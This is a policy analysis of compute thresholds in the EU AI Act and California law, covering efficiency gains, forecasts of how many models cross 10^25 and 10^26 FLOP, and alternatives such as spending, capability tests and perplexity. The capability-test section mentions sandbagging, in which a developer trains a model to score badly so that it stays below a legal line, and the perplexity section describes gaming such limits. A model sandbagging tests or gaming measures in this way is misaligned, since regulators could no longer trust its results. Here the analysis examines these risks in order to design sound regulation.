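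The gap in that example is smaller when measured in operations. Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens, for a total of about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion tokens, for a total of about 3.8 × 10^24. Meta's newer model therefore used about a fifth of the compute, rather than a twentieth. A fivefold difference within seven months still supports Hooker's argument that no compute threshold corresponds to the same level of capability for long.

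Heim and Koessler agree that the compute needed for a given capability falls, but they think a threshold should pick out the newest leading models, whose abilities nobody has yet examined, so that regulators can look at those first. Erben and colleagues take the same approach in their study for the Joint Research Centre, so they treat updates to the threshold as part of the system. The AI Act fits this view because it lets the Commission amend the threshold as algorithms improve.

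*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2024), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, gives the main reason why efficiency gains need not make a compute threshold useless. Better methods let more developers reach any given capability (the access effect), but they also let each developer, including those with the most compute, get more from the compute it already has (the performance effect).

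Suppose a leading developer used 2 × 10^25 operations for a training run in 2023 and a smaller one used 10^24. If training methods become three times as efficient each year and both developers use the same amount of compute as before, then by 2026 the leader's run is equivalent to 5.4 × 10^26 operations at 2023 efficiency and the smaller developer's is equivalent to 2.7 × 10^25. The smaller developer has passed the leader's 2023 level but is still behind the leader by a factor of twenty. In practice the gap may widen, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in compute for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year, and many of the best methods work better at large scale.

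This answers most of Hooker's evidence, which compares newer models with older ones. The defence would be much weaker if a developer took the lead with far less compute than its rivals were using at the same time. DeepSeek came fairly close to doing so in December 2024. A new and much more efficient approach to AI could have the same effect, and Barnett warns that one might make training-compute thresholds obsolete. Reinforcement learning also makes it more likely that a developer will lead with far less compute, since better training after the pre-training stage could put it ahead for a while.

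Even a threshold that finds the leading models gives regulators only a limited time to prepare for everyone else. If a capability first appears in a model trained with F operations, it can appear below a threshold of T after about:

ln(F/T) ÷ ln(g) years

If a capability first appears at 3 × 10^26 operations, developers can reproduce it below 10^25 after about three years if efficiency improves threefold a year, eighteen months if it improves tenfold, and ten months if it improves 60-fold. During that time, officials can study the capability in a model whose developer has to report on it, and software companies or hospitals can strengthen their defences. Using more compute to answer queries can shorten the period further. After that, the threshold no longer identifies which developers have the capability, and other laws have to deal with the models below it.

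A permanent ban on training above a certain amount of compute cannot use this defence, because its purpose is to stop anyone from building a dangerous model. If such a model would take 10^26 operations with today's methods and the ban starts at 10^24, someone could legally build one after about four years if efficiency improves threefold a year, or two years if it improves tenfold. Barnett accepts that governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and that eventually people could train a dangerous model on clusters too small to monitor. The plan Barnett describes therefore also restricts research that would make AI training more efficient. Restricting research is far more intrusive than requiring reports, and inspectors would find new ideas much harder to detect than data centres.

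## Changing the numbers or drawing the line on something else

Developers have mostly used better training methods along with more compute, not in place of it. These methods let some capable models stay under a fixed threshold, but many others cross it as developers use more compute, and regulators then have to supervise every model that does.

### How many models are above each threshold

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite estimates that about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP by April 2025 and that two had passed 10^26. They forecast how these numbers would grow in three steps:

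- They projected the compute available for all AI work. One analysis had it growing 3.4-fold a year, while the historical record suggested 6.3-fold. They gave the first figure three times the weight of the second, which comes to (3 × 3.4 + 6.3) ÷ 4, or about 4.1-fold a year.
- They assumed that developers would spend 40% of this compute on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to running models and to experiments.
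- They divided the training compute among large and small models in roughly the proportions of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

The table sets their results beside the projection by Epoch AI, which extends to 2030.

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
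| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 models | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 models | About 10 to 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2030 | 235 models | 61 to 528 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% confidence intervals, while Epoch AI's run from its conservative scenario to its aggressive one. Epoch AI also counts a base model and everything built on it as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count once.

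Neither forecast gives the number of models that a law will cover. As Kumar and Manning point out, the EU would not regulate a model released only in China, and it is unclear whether the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models extend to image and video generators. Companies that modify other developers' models could push the number up. The uncertainty is large even over short periods. Erben and colleagues' projection for the year to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25.

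A firm count of models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026 is hard to find, because many developers do not disclose their training compute and the Commission does not seem to have published its list of systemic-risk models. In April 2026, Luca Bertuzzi reported for the regulatory news service MLex that people expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the following months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

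Raising the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would have excluded 28 of the 30 models above 10^25 in April 2025. On the central forecasts, it would exclude only about half of the models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, 84 out of 165.

### Why one fact favours a lower number and another a higher one

Whether a threshold has become too high or too low depends on which models it is meant to cover. In December 2023, 10^25 FLOP could serve as a threshold both for models about as capable as GPT-4 and for the most advanced models in existence, because these were the same models. After three years of progress, models about as capable as GPT-4 are no longer the most advanced.

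A regulator who wanted to keep covering every model as capable as one trained with 10^25 operations in 2023 would have to lower the threshold as training methods improved. The threshold would need to fall to about 3.7 × 10^23 operations by December 2026 if efficiency tripled each year, which is the slow end of the estimates.

A regulator who wanted the threshold to stay as close to the largest training run as it was in 2023 would have to raise it at the rate those runs grow. At 4.6-fold a year, that gives:

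10^25 × 4.6^3 ≈ 9.7 × 10^26

These two figures differ by a factor of about 2,600, so no compromise between them would serve either purpose well. The lower one would cover Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024 that few people would call a systemic risk. Erben and colleagues warn that lowering the threshold would bring in many such older systems, and that the law might need a further condition, such as a development cut-off date, to exclude them.

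They recommend using compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which means raising the threshold over time. They also argue for raising it because a model that was once risky may stop being so as society adapts, for example when defenders get the same tools as attackers, and because regulators can examine only so many models properly. If 165 models were above the threshold, the 36-person evaluation unit that Stan described would have more than four models per person.

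Limited capacity is a sound reason for a regulator to examine fewer models closely, but a weaker reason to stop requiring developers to report the rest. If efficiency triples each year, a training run of 9 × 10^25 operations in December 2026 is equivalent to about 2.4 × 10^27 operations at 2023 efficiency, or roughly 120 times the usual estimate for GPT-4. A threshold of 10^26 would exempt that model from automatic scrutiny, although the EU wrote its rule with GPT-4 in mind. A regulator short of staff could instead keep the notification duty at 10^25 and reserve its own testing for models above 10^26. The EU would have to change more than the number to do this, because a single threshold currently triggers all the duties.

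### Who can change the numbers

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act directs the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when technological developments make it necessary. A delegated act is a measure that changes a non-essential part of a law without a new law. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three months or revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

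This is fast for legislation but slow compared with the growth of AI training runs. If the largest runs grow 4.6-fold a year, they grow by almost half in three months and more than double in six. A threshold that matches the largest runs on the day the Commission adopts it could therefore be about half their size when it takes effect.

Early in 2026 the Commission seemed likely to use this power. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note, seen by MLex, that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but moved work on the criteria for systemic risk down the list. These priorities fit together awkwardly, because the Commission needs those criteria to designate models below the threshold, and raising the threshold would leave more models below it. By April, according to Bertuzzi, experts and EU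 governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Council and the Parliament adopted it on 29 May, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) postpones many rules for high-risk systems but amends nothing between Articles 50 and 56, so the 10^25 threshold in Article 51 is unchanged. It repeats the Commission's power to change the threshold, which runs until August 2029 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. It also says that the AI Office should receive adequate resources, subject to the normal budget procedure, which may slightly weaken the argument for raising the threshold because the office has limited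 capacity.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold, but it has kept studying the kind of evidence a review would need. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on technological developments, including capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

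California's threshold is harder to change. The vetoed *SB 1047* would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027. An earlier version of SB 53 would also have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but legislators replaced this power with an annual report, according to a September 2025 California State Assembly analysis. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definitions, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Only the legislature can act on those recommendations.

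As far as public records show, the first report had not come out by early December 2026. In August, the State of California's tracker of official reports listed the deadline but no filed report in its entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

A developer who wants a higher threshold in California therefore has to persuade a majority of legislators, which makes 10^26 a firmer commitment there than 10^25 is in Europe. The same requirement makes an outdated figure more likely to stay in the law. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law's limited scope but expects it to need repeated updates, because a static threshold becomes a worse measure over time of the capability it was meant to capture.

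### The proposal to move Europe to 10^26

Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They thought 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They also suggested reviewing the threshold twice a year, considering how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient.

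The study's position on the reviews is less settled than its summary implies. In the chapter that compares methods, the researchers lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. They worry that companies would time their training runs and disclosures around fixed review dates. For instance, a developer planning a run of 5 × 10^25 operations in November might wait for a January review that could exempt it. Continuous assessment avoids this but gives companies less warning, and the researchers admit that a company could face an assessment it had not planned for.

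An industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, also asked for a threshold of 10^26, ideally before the duties began in August 2025. It argued that 10^25 was too blunt and covered less capable models than legislators had intended. It also requested a change to the counting rules in the Commission's draft. Under those rules, a company that modified a model just below 10^25 could push the total over the threshold and take on every duty, so it might avoid even small safety improvements. The final guidelines largely met this objection with the one-third rule for outside companies, but a developer that improves its own model still faces the same incentive.

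The researchers and the industry submission both proposed 10^26, the researchers to reduce the burden on officials and the industry to reduce the burden on companies. Both had good reasons to want a higher threshold, but they went to the next power of ten rather than deriving an exact figure. The researchers wanted to cover the top 10 to 20 models, and 10^26 suited that target for a while, since Epoch AI projected about ten models above that amount by 2026. But a threshold of 8 × 10^25 would have suited the target about as well, and nobody seems to have proposed it.

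The fit would not have lasted, because Epoch AI's central projection for the start of 2027 is already above the target.

### What a move does to a focal point

Once the Commission has raised the threshold, it will find the next request harder to refuse. Today it can tell a company asking for 2 × 10^25 that the figure has not changed since 2023. After a move to 10^26, a company asking for another increase could reply that the Commission raised the threshold when too many models had crossed it, and that too many have now crossed the new one.

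Companies also act differently in the meantime if they expect the threshold to move again. Suppose 28 models lie between the old threshold and the proposed one, as in April 2025, and complying would cost $5 million per model (the invented figure used earlier). A higher threshold would save their developers $140 million in total, so lobbying that made this change five percentage points more likely would be worth $7 million to them. A developer that expects to be exempt within a year also has less reason to hire a safety team now.

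Changing the threshold does less damage to it as a focal point if every move goes from one power of ten to the next. Companies and officials would still share the expectation that the threshold is a power of ten, even if no particular one stood out as much. A request for 2 × 10^26 would then be as hard to justify as one for 2 × 10^25 is now.

Moving the threshold only in tenfold steps would make the adjustment very coarse. At 4.6-fold growth a year, the compute used in the largest training run increases tenfold in about 18 months. If the Commission set the threshold at a tenth of the largest run and then waited for a tenfold step, the threshold would fall to a hundredth of the largest run before each move. Officials would have too few models to look at just after a change and too many just before the next one.

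The law could instead set the threshold by a formula, for example at one tenth of the largest known training run. Kumar and Manning tested a threshold of this kind and found that it would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35.

In the 2023 data, the largest model used 5 × 10^25 operations, and all the models within a factor of ten of it, including the largest, used 1.22 × 10^26 together. That leaves 7.2 × 10^25 for the others, each of which used between 5 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25. There must therefore have been at least two others and at most fourteen, which gives a count of 3 to 15 models. The count would have been the same if every run had been a hundred times larger, because it depends on how developers divide compute between large and small models, not on how much compute they have.

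A developer would find it harder to know where such a threshold was. Suppose the largest known run used 5 × 10^26 operations, which puts the threshold at 5 × 10^25, and a company starts training a model with 6 × 10^25. It notifies the regulator and prepares its safety tests. Two months later a rival reveals a run of 10^27, the threshold doubles to 10^26, and the company's duties disappear although its model hasn't changed. Any error in the estimate of the largest run would also make the threshold wrong, and outsiders' estimates can be off by a factor of two.

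Erben and colleagues add that leading companies could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. A company that announced one enormous training run would exempt its own and everyone else's mid-sized models from scrutiny. The researchers' most serious objection is that the formula counts only compute, so it would miss a very capable model that an efficient developer trained with a twentieth of the leader's compute.

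Some of these problems come from surprise, which a legislature can avoid by publishing a schedule of future thresholds. The threshold might be 10^25 FLOP until the end of one year, 10^26 for the next 18 months and 10^27 after that. Schelling's department store could similarly post a sign directing lost couples to the information booth before noon and to the north entrance afterwards. Couples who had read the sign would still find each other, because each could expect the other to check the time.

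A published schedule could hold at least as well as a fixed number. A company that wanted an early increase would be asking officials to break a plan, and the officials could point to the date when the increase was already due. Erben and colleagues more cautiously suggest that regulators publish non-binding ranges for future thresholds, based on the growth of compute. Since training runs usually take two to six months, even a year's warning would cover most developers' plans.

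A schedule depends on a forecast. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, investors lose confidence and spending on the largest clusters levels off once the current ones are finished. If the largest run stayed at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the threshold still rose to 10^27 on schedule, the law would cover nobody. Legislators could guard against this by letting each increase take effect only after a certain number of models had passed the new threshold. Companies would then know the size of the next increase but not its date, which is still more than they would know under a formula.

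### Other things a law could measure

These thresholds all still measure compute, so they miss capability that comes from better methods. Other proposed measures can be judged by whether people would recognise the line, whether developers would know before training if they would cross it, how easily they could manipulate the result, and how long the line would last.

| Line | Easy to recognise | Known before training | Hard to manipulate | Lasting |
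|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 or 10^26 operations | Yes, within the field | Yes, roughly | Fairly, once officials settle what counts | A few years |
| One tenth of the largest known run | The formula is, the current figure is not | Only until somebody trains a larger model | Less so, since leaders control what they disclose | Yes, while compute tracks capability |
| Company revenue | Yes | Yes, from last year's accounts | Fairly | Until ordinary growth carries many firms past it |
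| Company spending on AI research | Yes | Mostly | Depends on the accounting rules | Until ordinary growth carries many firms past it |
| Results on capability tests | Depends on the test | No | No, since a developer can aim for a low score | Until most models pass the test |
| Perplexity | Only to specialists | Roughly, by extrapolating from smaller runs | No | Withstands better pretraining, but not more reinforcement learning |

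### Revenue and spending

California already uses revenue to decide which frontier developers owe the heavier duties. Companies calculate revenue for investors and tax authorities anyway, and understating it to avoid those duties would get them in trouble with both. But a revenue threshold is as arbitrary as a compute threshold. A July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly describes a new revenue test of $100 million, added to avoid overburdening smaller startups. By the time Newsom signed the bill that September, the figure was $500 million. Both are round numbers, and the danger of AI had not changed between the two dates.

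In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI rules should apply to the largest developers instead of to individual models. They argue that a developer's spending on AI research and development could trigger the rules. Many of the risks depend on how a company behaves across all its work, including how it secures its systems and how it uses models it has not released.

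A spending test would remove several of the counting problems that compute thresholds create. In the earlier distillation example, regulators would not need to decide which model to assign the parent model's compute to, because the company paid for both. Reinforcement learning, discarded experiments and a long series of small updates would count for the same reason. A developer also couldn't escape the test by stopping one run slightly early.

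A limit on annual spending would also raise accounting problems. A company that buys $1.2 billion of chips and spreads the cost over four years reports $300 million a year, while one that rents the same computing power reports the cost as it uses it. A limit of $1 billion a year could therefore cover the second company but not the first. Erben and colleagues raise similar doubts about a limit on the cost of a single training run, since nobody has settled whether to include salaries or failed experiments.

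They also note that computation gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 each year. A limit of $7 million, roughly the cost of 10^25 operations in 2024, would therefore correspond to about 2.5 × 10^25 operations three years later. The number of operations allowed under the limit would rise without a vote, though much more slowly than the number used to train frontier models.

The industry submission *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* objects that investment is an even worse indicator of a model's abilities than compute. That is probably right for a single model, but it matters less if the aim is to identify the few organisations likely to build the next frontier model, since nearly all of them spend enormous sums. The main weakness of a spending test is that it would miss a small company with an unusually efficient method, for the same reason a compute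 threshold would. A test based on the company also has to limit which models it covers, or a very large firm would have to file safety reports even for simple models such as spam filters. SB 53 does this by combining its revenue test with the 10^26 threshold.

### Tested capabilities

Tests of what a model can do are the most closely tied to a law's purpose. They also seem to provide a natural boundary, which compute lacks. "Able to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon" describes a difference in kind, and people can understand it without knowing what a FLOP is.

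The boundary becomes artificial again when an official has to write the test. Someone must choose the questions, the amount of help the model gets and the pass mark, and a model that scores 79% will hardly differ from one that scores 80%. The industry submission shows how much room this leaves for argument. The draft European code of practice let developers skip some safety work on a modified model if it scored no higher than the original on any leading test of general ability. The submission wanted this to apply if the model scored no higher in a majority of relevant categories, and it listed six:

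- general reasoning;
- science and mathematics;
- spatial understanding;
- work with long texts;
- planning and the use of tools;
- software engineering.

A majority would be four of the six categories, so a modified model could beat the original at planning and software engineering, the two most relevant to cyberattacks, and still count as no more capable.

Erben and colleagues list other weaknesses of testing. Results change with the wording of the questions, and testers may miss an ability because they did not find the right way to draw it out. A developer can also make a model underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A company that wants to stay below a compute threshold has to train a smaller model or falsify its records, but to stay below a test threshold it may only need to train the model to answer certain questions badly. Combining scores from a varied set of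 tests would make this harder.

Timing is still the larger obstacle to capability tests, so they work better as a second stage, after regulators have used compute or spending to identify which developers to ask. California's legislators moved in this direction in July 2025. According to the California State Assembly, committee amendments that month required developers to set capability thresholds in their own safety protocols and to disclose when a model exceeded them.

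### Perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested setting the limits in terms of perplexity, the measure of text prediction that Pachocki had put forward a week earlier.

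A threshold based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold because it reflects improvements in data and model design. A model that reaches a given score with a tenth of the usual compute is treated the same as one that used the full amount. Developers can also use scaling laws to estimate a large run's score from smaller runs.

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and an offer to collaborate. He objected that perplexity misses what reinforcement learning adds, that companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and would be subject to any limit, so it is not neutral. Still, his first objection is hard to answer, given the gap in ability between GPT-4o and o3.

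Gaming is a particular problem because companies normally want the best score they can get, but under a limit they would want a worse one. A developer could finish pretraining with some material that made its model slightly worse at predicting the test text but no worse at anything its customers cared about.

Even if companies reported their log-perplexity scores honestly, the scores would not be directly comparable, because log-perplexity is an average per token and developers split text into tokens in different ways. A model that scores 0.60 with tokens averaging four characters is a better predictor than one that scores 0.50 with tokens averaging 2.5 characters, because lower scores are better and their scores per character are 0.15 and 0.20. Measuring per character would solve this particular problem.

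Choosing the text is harder. A limit of 0.5 is as round as 10^25, but officials would also have to specify which text the model has to predict. OpenAI's published figures used a sample of its own private code, which other companies cannot test their models on. If a regulator published a standard text, developers could train on it, or avoid training on anything like it. If the regulator kept the text secret, developers could not work out in advance which side of the limit their next model would fall on. With a compute threshold, they can do this by multiplying parameters by tokens.
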